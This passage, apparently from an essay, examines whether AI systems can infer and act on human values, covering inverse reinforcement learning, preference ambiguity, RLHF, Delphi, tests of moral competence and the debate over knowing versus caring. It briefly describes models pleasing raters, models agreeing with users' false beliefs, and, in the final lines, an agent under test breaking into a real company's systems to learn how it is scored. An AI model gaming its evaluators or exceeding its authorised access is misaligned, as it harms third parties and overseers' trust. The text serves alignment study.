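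Suppose Ruth's nephew, who hopes that she will change her will and leave him her house, has also spoken to the son and noticed the paper and the stamp. He tells her the truth gently, in one plain sentence, and stays with her while she cries. He could correctly explain why she had a right to know. He and Daniel would act alike that afternoon, but if the son rang back the next day to say he was coming after all, Daniel would run to tell her and the nephew would keep quiet.

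### Seeing a reason and acting on it

McDowell would deny that the nephew sees the situation as Daniel does. He held that nobody who fails to act virtuously can exactly share a virtuous person's view of the situation. His example is a man who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. If the man is fully virtuous, his friend's trouble stands out as the fact that matters. He doesn't weigh it against the attractions of the party, because it silences them, so that in this situation they are no reason to go. If he stays with his friend but longs for the party, he has merely controlled himself. If he goes to the party, he may still know that his friend is unhappy, but desire has clouded his appreciation of that fact.

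This describes many lapses well. A man eager to leave will often persuade himself that his friend would rather be alone. It is less convincing for a woman in a deep depression who sees exactly what her friend needs, judges that nothing else matters as much, and still can't make herself call. Her trouble seems to lie in her will. McDowell can insist that her view must be clouded somehow, but if failing to act is the only evidence of clouding, he has made acting part of what he means by seeing clearly.

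The nephew's case is different because he may have no desire distracting him from what he knows. McDowell can say, rightly it seems, that the nephew registers the facts about Ruth without seeing them as reasons for *him* to do anything. But McDowell also acknowledged in a note that a person can sometimes appreciate a way of thinking from the inside without sharing it, if it is close enough to one of their own. Novelists do this with their characters, and a good swindler may do it with honest people. The nephew could then know what a good friend would notice and what she would do about it. He might even carry on with his scheme while judging it contemptible by the standards of worth that Charles Taylor called strong evaluation.

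Aristotle's test of the deliberate error now looks less decisive. If the nephew deliberately keeps quiet about the son's call, his silence counts heavily against his character, but it doesn't show that he failed to recognise what Ruth needed, just as the pianist's deliberate wrong note doesn't show that she can't play. The test shows that being good is more than a skill, but recognising what is good could still be one, at least in part.

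The claim that a skilled agent cannot have any know-what is therefore too strong. Skill may include discerning what matters in a situation and why, but this discernment doesn't guarantee a commitment to act on it. Someone who follows McDowell in holding that discernment requires this commitment can make the same objection by saying that no amount of skill guarantees discernment.

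## Can values be inferred from behaviour?

Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine's purpose had better be the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He thought the danger came from poor communication, because a person and a machine are foreign to each other. If the person conveys only part of their common purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. The owner of the bottle factory, for example, never conveyed that he hoped to sell the bottles.

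Researchers later proposed that a machine could infer the purpose by watching people. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains someone's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, published algorithms for this inverse problem in 2000. With this method, the factory owner would not have to list everything he cares about, because the machine could learn from years of his decisions that he stops production when stocks are high.

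### How the inference works

The method needs a record of choices and a model of how people choose. A computer then searches for the reward function that best fits the record, given the model.

Take a woman who drives home either by the motorway or by a coast road that takes ten minutes longer. A researcher might assume that the reward of each route depends on its length and its scenery, and that she chooses by this rule:

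P(A) / P(B) = exp(b × (R_A − R_B))

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that she takes each route, R_A and R_B are the rewards, and b is how reliably she picks the better one. When b is 0 she chooses at random, and when b is very large she almost always takes the route with the higher reward. Economists call this the logit rule, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a similar formula in physics.

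If b is above 0 and she takes each road half the time, the two rewards must be equal, so the scenery is worth ten minutes to her. The researcher can then predict that she will usually take the coast road when roadworks delay the motorway by half an hour, even if such a delay has never happened before. A program that only copied her past choices would have no basis for this prediction.

Choices also affect later choices, so the full model adds the immediate reward of an action to the discounted value of the situations likely to follow. The computer starts with a trial reward function, calculates how a person with those rewards would behave, compares this with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the rewards until the match is as close as possible. Economists independently developed very similar mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement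 Learning*. One group estimated what Danish car buyers wanted while Denmark's tax on new cars was among the highest in the world, then used the result to predict the effects of a lower tax. Other researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

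AI researchers often treat the randomness in the rule as error by the driver. Economists suppose instead that she always takes the road that is best for her that day, for reasons they can't observe, such as a headache or a guest coming to dinner. If these hidden reasons follow a particular statistical distribution, her choices will obey exactly the same rule. So we can't tell from a record of her choices whether she ever makes a mistake, even if it fits the rule perfectly.

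### One record, several explanations

Suppose a man goes for a walk instead of watching television on 88 per cent of evenings. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. By the logit rule, b multiplied by the difference in reward must therefore be about 2. All of these explanations fit equally well:

- b = 1 and the difference is 2. He chooses fairly reliably and clearly prefers walking.
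- b = 2 and the difference is 1. He chooses more reliably but prefers walking only half as much.
- b = −1 and the difference is −2. He prefers television and usually does the opposite of what he wants.

A machine designed to help him should put his walking shoes by the door if b is positive and hide them if b is negative. Watching him for another year would make the figure of 88 per cent more precise, but it would not show which sign b has. This is the formal version of Scheffler's difficulty with the torpedo, whose course fitted several goals.

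Doubling b and halving every reward leaves his preferences in the same order, so the choice between the first two explanations often doesn't matter, but it does if b can vary. Suppose he walks on only 73 per cent of evenings after a hard day at work. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm is about 1. Either he wants the walk half as much when he is tired, or he wants it just as much and chooses half as reliably. He might resent a reminder in the first case but welcome it in the second. Behaviour also only partly reveals what an agent believes about the world, which is the subject of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). For example, the man may go for walks because he wrongly thinks his television is broken.

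Some ambiguity remains even if people never make mistakes. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. An extreme case, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions, gives zero reward to everything, so that whatever a person does is as good as anything else. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states how far the ambiguity extends for people who follow the logit rule. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and change the reward r to

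r′ = r + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

where β is the discount on the future. The new rewards produce the same behaviour as the old ones. For example, one reward function might give a lawyer 10 points for becoming a judge. Another might also give her 3 points for joining a large firm on the way and take 3 away when she leaves it. If we ignore discounting, every path to becoming a judge earns 10 points under both, so her career doesn't show whether she likes the firm.

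New circumstances can distinguish between these two reward functions. If the firm offers her a permanent partnership worth 8 points, she will refuse it under the first, because becoming a judge is worth 10, but accept it under the second, because leaving to become a judge is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a more serious ambiguity, which can remain however many situations we observe. It arises when people may be making mistakes and we don't know which of their choices are mistaken.

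### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule could separate a person's values from her errors. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes all her reasoning, haste and bias. They assumed that an observer already knows her behaviour π, meaning exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer could not help. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

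Without further restrictions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Anna buys cigarettes on Fridays and throws them away on Saturdays. A sensible explanation is that she values her health and gives in when she is tired. But simpler explanations also fit her behaviour. Perhaps she values nothing, and her planner just produces these actions. Perhaps she never makes a mistake, and each action is exactly what she wants at that moment. Or perhaps she is so bad at getting what she wants that she always does what she wants least.

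Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate a description of it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate Anna's behaviour. The three odd explanations need little more than that, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the shortest. The sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of her actions are lapses and how much tiredness affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that it has to be longer, but they argued for it by pointing out that human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

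Their other main result doesn't depend on that step. If we reverse Anna's rewards and also reverse how her planner uses them, her behaviour stays the same. A program that looks for the lowest score is about as short as one that looks for the highest. The sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of about the same length, in which Anna wants to be ill and keeps failing, and a machine that accepted this opposite explanation would offer her cigarettes.

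Armstrong and Mindermann compared their result to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Anna wants is a fact about her, whether or not anyone ought to help her get it. But in both cases, to reach the conclusion you need a premise that you can't get from observation alone.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that more records of the same kind can't replace this premise. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, a procedure that takes the right action in one with probability q can take the right action in the other with probability at most 1 − q. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Someone's preferences could still be learned through reliable statements from the person, experiments,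 or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

The most direct solution is to assume a value for b. If the man who goes for walks has b = 1, the difference in reward must be 2. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), from Russell's group at Berkeley, show how much such an assumption contributes. They consider people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which option is best for her, but we can't reliably learn how much she prefers it. Someone who loves thrillers and someone who likes them slightly more than comedies might both end up watching only thrillers.

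We can learn more if the viewer follows the logit rule with a known b and her estimates of what she likes approach the truth. She will then still watch a comedy now and then, and the proportion of comedies shows how much less she likes them than thrillers. But we can infer this from her mistakes only because we have assumed in advance what kind of mistakes she makes.

The time people take to decide can also help. In one standard psychological model, a person accumulates evidence for two options until one reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is stronger, and a more cautious person has a higher threshold. Someone with a preference of strength 1 and a threshold of 1 will pick the preferred option 88 per cent of the time, as will someone with a preference of strength 2 and a threshold of one half, but the second person will decide four times as fast. *Preference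 Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) treat response times as evidence of how strong a preference is. We still can't tell from the times that b is positive, because someone drawn just as strongly towards the option they least wanted would take just as long.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more general assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, Anna buys cigarettes on Fridays because habit takes less effort than planning, and what she does after careful thought is better evidence of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this *may* solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It does count against the mirror image, in which Anna consistently works against herself. But if she throws away her cigarettes after a weekend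 of thinking, someone defending the mirror image could say that thinking made her even better at frustrating her own wishes. We reject that explanation because we assume that people think in order to get what they value.

An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who perceive their own results inaccurately. Suppose a diner remembers every good meal as good, but remembers half of the bad ones as good too. At a restaurant where 40 per cent of the meals are good, she will remember 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent as good. If her memory distorts every restaurant's record in this way, she will make the same choices as an unbiased diner in a town with better restaurants. An observer who sees only where she eats can only guess which of the two diners she is.

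Biechy and colleagues proved that experiments can reveal a different error, confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results more heavily the more confident she already is. The observer arranges a run of bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner will eventually go elsewhere, but a biased one who was confident enough at the start will probably return. The test cannot reveal some constant biases, such as overlooking a share of the good meals while noticing every bad one. Someone must also decide whether it is acceptable to spoil a person's meals to learn what she likes. Biechy and colleagues assume throughout that the diner is trying to eat well.

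### Asking people

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only observes the person, but it could also ask her what she wants. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine play a game with a shared reward function that only the person knows.

For example, a robot tidying a flat finds a pile of old newspapers. It calculates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone and a 40 per cent chance that she is keeping them. Throwing them out is worth 10 points in the first case and −20 in the second, so on average it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Leaving them is worth 0. If asking loses 1 point and she answers truthfully, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, and for similar reasons it may let her stop it. This addresses Wiener's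 worry about machines that we can't interrupt in time.

The robot still needs a model of how her answers relate to what she wants. A polite owner might say "whatever's easiest" while hoping it will leave the papers alone. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects in a draft paper that the machine will eventually treat its learning as complete, whether or not it has learned the right thing (Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*). She also doubts that anyone can specify all the restrictions an ordinary request leaves unstated. For example, someone who asks to go to the shop doesn't mean every day. Designers can reply that a machine should never become completely certain, but that helps only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Otherwise, more answers may make it confident of something false.

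Companies that build language models ask people to make large numbers of comparisons, each time looking at two answers to the same question and choosing the one they think is better. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the differences between scores predict these choices, usually by the logit rule with b fixed at 1. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. By fixing b, they assume that raters tend to choose the answer that is really better. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the comparisons determine only differences between scores, and only for the kinds of answer that people compared.

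Combining many raters' choices adds another ambiguity. If 88 per cent of choices favour answer A over answer B, every rater may prefer A by the same moderate amount, or 88 per cent of raters may strongly prefer A while the others strongly prefer B. Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority preferences. If one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A reward model would have to score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses this old voting paradox as a limit on reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that even for one person, a single score compresses many different considerations.

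### Preferences and reasons

Even a complete and accurate record of someone's preferences could omit her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference only orders options and doesn't include the reason for the order. Three people might always order the vegetarian dish, one because of her religion, one because she pities animals and one because of her cholesterol. Their choices are the same until a restaurant offers meat grown from cells without killing an animal. To predict what each would want, and would still endorse on reflection, we need to know what they care about.

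Reward functions also have difficulty with values that depend on the past. They usually assign a reward to each situation and action, then add these up. But giving a neighbour £20 may be a gift or the repayment of a debt, depending on what happened last week. A programmer can include the history in the description of the situation, but has to know in advance which parts of it will matter. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem, but it allows functions that fit what someone did and are no help in predicting what she would want next. If she buys ten apples and then two oranges, one such function gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else.

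Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and decides. This model could represent someone who has no settled way to compare political freedom with escape from poverty, whereas a single score would force a comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system may have helped shape the preferences it satisfies.

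In 2025 Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called for "thick models of value". They argued that utility functions, preference orderings and unstructured text do not reliably separate what people value from other signals. Thick models would represent values and norms with more structure, so that a system could distinguish lasting values from passing wants and apply those values in new situations.

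These proposals describe values better than a single score does, but a richer model can usually explain the same choices in more ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone might not be enough to infer the concepts behind them. They suggest that language models could help, because people explain their reasons in writing. A simple reward function may still be enough where people have already decided how to weigh one thing against another, as many drivers have with time and scenery.

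### Choices that create reasons

Chang argues that preferences are the wrong target, because even well-informed and consistent preferences may be selfish, like the swindler's. Her standard is more demanding than the usual one in value learning, because a method could discover what the swindler thinks is worth pursuing without showing that he is right.

Her other main objection concerns hard choices. Suppose a graduate could become a doctor or join an orchestra, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the doctor should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A reward function can't represent this relation, because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal. Under the logit rule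 with b = 1, two equally rewarding options each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Improving one by half a point should raise its chance to 62 per cent, but in a hard choice a small improvement may make no difference.

Chang uses the taste of two teas to answer the objection that the graduate doesn't know which career is better. You have all the information there is about how the teas taste to you now, and you may still judge that neither tastes better and that they are not equally good. This is a good reason to doubt that every hard choice comes from ignorance, though people can be unsure about their own experiences.

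Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and thereby create a reason that she didn't have before. If the graduate commits herself to music, she has a stronger reason to practise all summer. An observer could not have inferred this reason from her earlier behaviour, because it did not yet exist. Predicting her commitment would not be enough either, since the reason exists only if she makes it. Chang therefore proposes that machines identify hard cases and leave them to people. A hiring committee that commits itself to valuing productivity over creativity would then inform the machine, which would adjust how it ranks later candidates.

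Even if commitment changes only what the graduate wants and not what she has reason to do, as a sceptic might say, her later wants would still depend on a decision she hasn't made. But the argument covers only choices between options that are on a par. Much of what a helpful machine needs to know, such as that parents want their children to be safe, doesn't depend on such choices.

### How people manage it

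Defenders of value learning can point out that people infer one another's values all the time. When Ruth asked for some paper and a stamp, Daniel worked out that she wanted to write to her son, and nobody would seriously consider that she hoped to lose touch with him.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that their result applies to people as well as machines, yet people often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. If people can succeed with such assumptions, engineers could try to give the same ones to a machine. Even the modest assumption that people usually choose what they prefer would rule out the explanation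 that the man secretly wants to watch television.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine could never infer what people value, but behaviour is still not enough, because someone has to supply the assumptions. That is harder where people don't share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer choosing between such assumptions would be making some of the judgements that the machine was supposed to learn.

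The reply also leaves a gap between inferring someone's values and caring about them, as the case of Ruth's nephew showed.

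## Do today's language models know human values, and do they act on them?

A record of when Anna buys and throws away her cigarettes isn't enough to tell whether she wants to be healthy. A letter in which she tells her sister she is ashamed of smoking again would be much better evidence. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing like this, in which people say what they want, argue about it and give reasons. Their training data therefore includes evidence that a program watching only choices never gets, although some of it is boasting and lies.

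"Knowing human values" can mean several things. A model might correctly predict what people would call wrong. It might also judge for the relevant reasons, so that its verdict depends on a victim's pain and not on the question's wording. And it might act on those judgements when someone gives it a task. Ruth's nephew, who could see what she needed but cared only about her house, shows that good judgement doesn't guarantee good conduct.

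### Predicting moral judgements

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a system called Delphi to predict what Americans would say about everyday behaviour. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi automates a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to present many people with many cases and look for the pattern behind their answers. The researchers preferred examples to rules partly because machines apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, and partly because examples leave less room for their own moral opinions.

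On judgements it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, scored 79.5 per cent. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, but 82.8 per cent once the researchers showed it some examples, so much of its initial shortfall may have arisen because the sort of answer they wanted was unclear. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the examples, so its earlier training on ordinary text had probably supplied most of what it needed.

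Delphi also responded to context. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added details to simpler ones. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's. When the size of the shift also counted, they agreed 74.5 per cent of the time.

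Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two examples from an earlier report. Delphi rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but rated doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". A person who understood why torture is wrong would not change her mind because the secrecy was worded differently.

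In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned people who were poor or homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The first wording can also be read as describing how societies treat the poor, in which case some of the rejections were accurate.

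A score for agreement with crowdworkers can't show whether the crowdworkers were right. Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive, and a similar system trained in a slave-owning county would have learned to label slavery as acceptable. Jiang and colleagues released their collection of judgements without endorsing it. Rawls had also seen the problem, and later argued that principles of justice and popular judgements should correct each other.

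*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes two corrections of this kind. The public had sent Delphi's website more than four million queries. The researchers collected new judgements on some of the queries it had got wrong and trained an improved version, which rejected 0.7 per cent of the statements about rights. They also built a hybrid system with ten moral rules, including one against killing. It breaks a description such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, gathers verdicts on the parts from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the overall verdict that best fits them all. The rules may well improve the answers, but the researchers decided that the machine needed them, which it hadn't learned from the crowd.

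*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi's training data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues had included such cases deliberately, citing psychologists who doubt that anyone can separate moral norms sharply from social ones. Even if those psychologists are right, the two judgements rest on different reasons, since outgrowing the allergy would make it fine to drink the soy milk but wouldn't affect the rule about coffee.

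### Right answers and right reasons

In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini and their co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed testing language models for moral competence as well as moral performance. A model performs well if it gives morally acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this distinction follows Noam Chomsky's between what speakers know of their language and what they say.

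*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one obstacle, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Models' training data very likely includes the standard dilemmas and extensive commentary on the answers. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and one of Haas's co-authors, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that testers therefore need questions that are new to the models and designed to keep them from simply predicting the answers we want. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships.

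Another obstacle is that moral judgements depend on many details at once. Haas and colleagues suggest changing those details one at a time. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he spent the afternoon. The verdict should change if he was arranging her surprise party, but not if he lied on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Testers need both kinds of change, because a model that condemned every lie would pass the Tuesday test, and a model that changed its verdict with every new word would pass the party test. Delphi's answers about the cat would fail this kind of testing.

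A model's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. The user's own views can also affect the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that training on human feedback has made some models agree with users' false beliefs. A tester could check for this by giving a model the same dilemma twice, with the user hinting at opposite opinions.

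The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Customs differ between societies, so a model used worldwide needs more than one standard. Models can also answer from several conflicting moral points of view. An actor can do this too, but we can ask him offstage what he thinks, and it is less clear where to look for a model's own opinion. May said in April 2026 that he didn't believe current systems were morally competent, though future ones might be.

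Others have begun to build more detailed tests. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complained that many existing tests use ready-made scenarios with the moral features already pointed out. They score five abilities separately:

- noticing the features that matter
- judging how much each one matters
- saying what reason each one gives
- reaching a coherent verdict
- recognising when more information is needed

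Some of the same researchers make a related complaint in *Beyond Verdicts*. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find that evaluations concentrate on whether models match human judgements. Testing whether models can recognise missing information is a good addition, because a friend who asks what happened before taking sides usually understands more than one who judges immediately.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which compared marking schemes for moral analyses. Each scheme lists the considerations that a good analysis of a case should mention. Schemes written by leading models included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. The paper argues that some earlier studies underestimated models because an open-ended question doesn't prompt a model to set out everything it could. This is good evidence that models can find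 what matters in a case when asked. But in ordinary life nobody asks, and Daniel had to notice the paper and the stamp for himself. A list of considerations also doesn't show which of them, if any, produced the verdict.

Somebody has to decide what belongs in a marking scheme. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tries to avoid this problem by testing whether a model's judgements meet structural conditions that should hold whatever their content, instead of comparing them with people's judgements. Such tests suit cases where people disagree about the right answer. But the swindler's values were coherent too, so passing the tests could be necessary for moral competence without being enough.

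### Do models have values of their own?

A model that can describe both a miser's values and a saint's may have no values of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large models do have values, in the sense of preferences that form a consistent order. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer.

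They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the answers, and if the fit is good, Mazeika and colleagues call the preferences coherent.

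The fit improved as models grew. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in less than 1 per cent of triples, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a similar test for moral competence.

An absence of cycles is weaker evidence of values than it sounds. Someone who ranked the 500 sentences by how cheerful they were would also produce no cycles, without necessarily wanting any of the things they describe. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment on means and ends provides better evidence. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which one starting point might lead to a good ending 70 per cent of the time and another only 20 per cent. Larger models' preferences between starting points came closer to what the endings and the odds would justify. This pattern disappeared when the researchers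 substituted unrealistic odds, which would be hard to explain by cheerful wording alone.

They also compared the preferences they had measured with what models chose in free text. For example, they asked models which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models picked the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. So the forced-choice answers do predict what models choose in free text, which Dennett would count in their favour. But these choices were hypothetical, and the models gave up nothing by making them.

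The results that attracted most attention were exchange rates between human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for two countries, saving N₁ people in the first is worth as much as saving N₂ in the second when

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

For GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, about ten American lives were worth as much as one Japanese life. If a = 1, that rate requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b, but if a = 0.5, the same gap would make one Japanese life worth a hundred American lives. For a given gap, the exchange rate becomes more extreme the less a model's answers depend on the number of people, so an enormous rate may reflect insensitivity to numbers as well as a preference between nations.

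GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, but Mazeika and colleagues treat the pattern in its choices as its real preferences. We often trust people's choices over their declarations because choosing can mean giving something up, as when someone who claims to love opera buys a ticket. GPT-4o gave up nothing in either case. Both its denial and its choices were answers to questions, and it isn't obvious why the single-letter answers should be better evidence of its preferences.

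In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that claim to measure which culture's values a model shares. These are that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They found serious problems with these assumptions and concluded that researchers should systematically check whether their results hold when the method changes.

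Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. But a model that always answers "A" then appears perfectly indifferent between the options, whether or not it is. Averaging across formats raises a bigger problem. If a model chooses an option 90 per cent of the time in a multiple-choice test and 30 per cent of the time when it writes a letter, the average of 60 per cent doesn't describe its behaviour in either format.

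The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a model's answers can follow a consistent order within one format and a rather different order in another. That regularity would be worth knowing about, but it would be odd to call it a value, since we expect someone who values honesty to value it in letters as well as in questionnaires. A consistent order also could not show that anything matters to the model, because that depends on whether the model has needs or feelings.

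Researchers can also change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. The model's political bias decreased, even in situations the training had not covered. A company could use the same technique to train a model towards the choices of its shareholders.

### Knowing what we want and not caring

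In the early 2010s, writers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a machine might know exactly what we want and still not act on it. They were answering the optimistic argument that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know that "make people happy" doesn't mean putting everyone on a drip of pleasant drugs.

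The reply is that a machine acts on the goal it has, whatever it later comes to understand. People have learned that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to children, and they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a machine built to maximise some measure of happiness could discover that its builders had meant something else and still have no reason to adopt their goal. Telling it to do what they meant once it was clever enough to understand wouldn't necessarily help, because the builders would have to give it that instruction while it was still too simple to grasp it.

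This is a sound argument against assuming that intelligence makes a machine good. Its last step fits language models less well, because they learn what words mean before developers train them to follow instructions. By then, a model can already tell a happy person from a drugged one. The developers still have to get the model to act on that understanding, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer, and the model might learn to please the raters instead.

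In 2023 a critic of the institute's position argued that its members had expected two separate problems to be hard: writing a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and making a machine pursue high scores. They had illustrated the first with a wish-granting machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it. The critic argued that GPT-4 would recognise at once what was wrong with that rescue. It could also report its judgement in readable words, so we might use its answers as the missing function. That makes its knowledge more useful than the knowledge of a machine that might lie or keep silent. The critic accepted that none of this shows that GPT-4 cares.

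Members of the institute replied that they had always expected clever machines to understand us, and that the hard part was getting them to care. The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "human values". One meant what people would say if asked, while the other meant something closer to what people would conclude after long reflection under ideal conditions, which nobody can check by asking.

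The critic has a good case on the narrower question. Unlike Wiener's monkey's paw, modern language models usually don't take requests too literally. If the owner of the bottle factory asked one to look for flaws in his plan, it would probably ask whether anyone was buying the bottles.

But judgement that is good enough for conversation may not be good enough for a machine to use as its criterion. Suppose a planning program considers 10,000 plans, of which 10 are excellent. A language model rates all 10 as excellent, but it also gives that rating to 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 plans. If the program picks at random from the plans rated excellent, it will pick a bad one about ten times out of eleven. A program that searches hard for a high rating is also likely to find cases where the rating is wrong, such as Delphi's verdict on genocide and jobs.

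### What bad conduct would leave open

Suppose researchers test an AI agent's skill at cyber attacks on a practice network, but the agent instead breaks into a real company's computers to look for information about how the researchers score the test.

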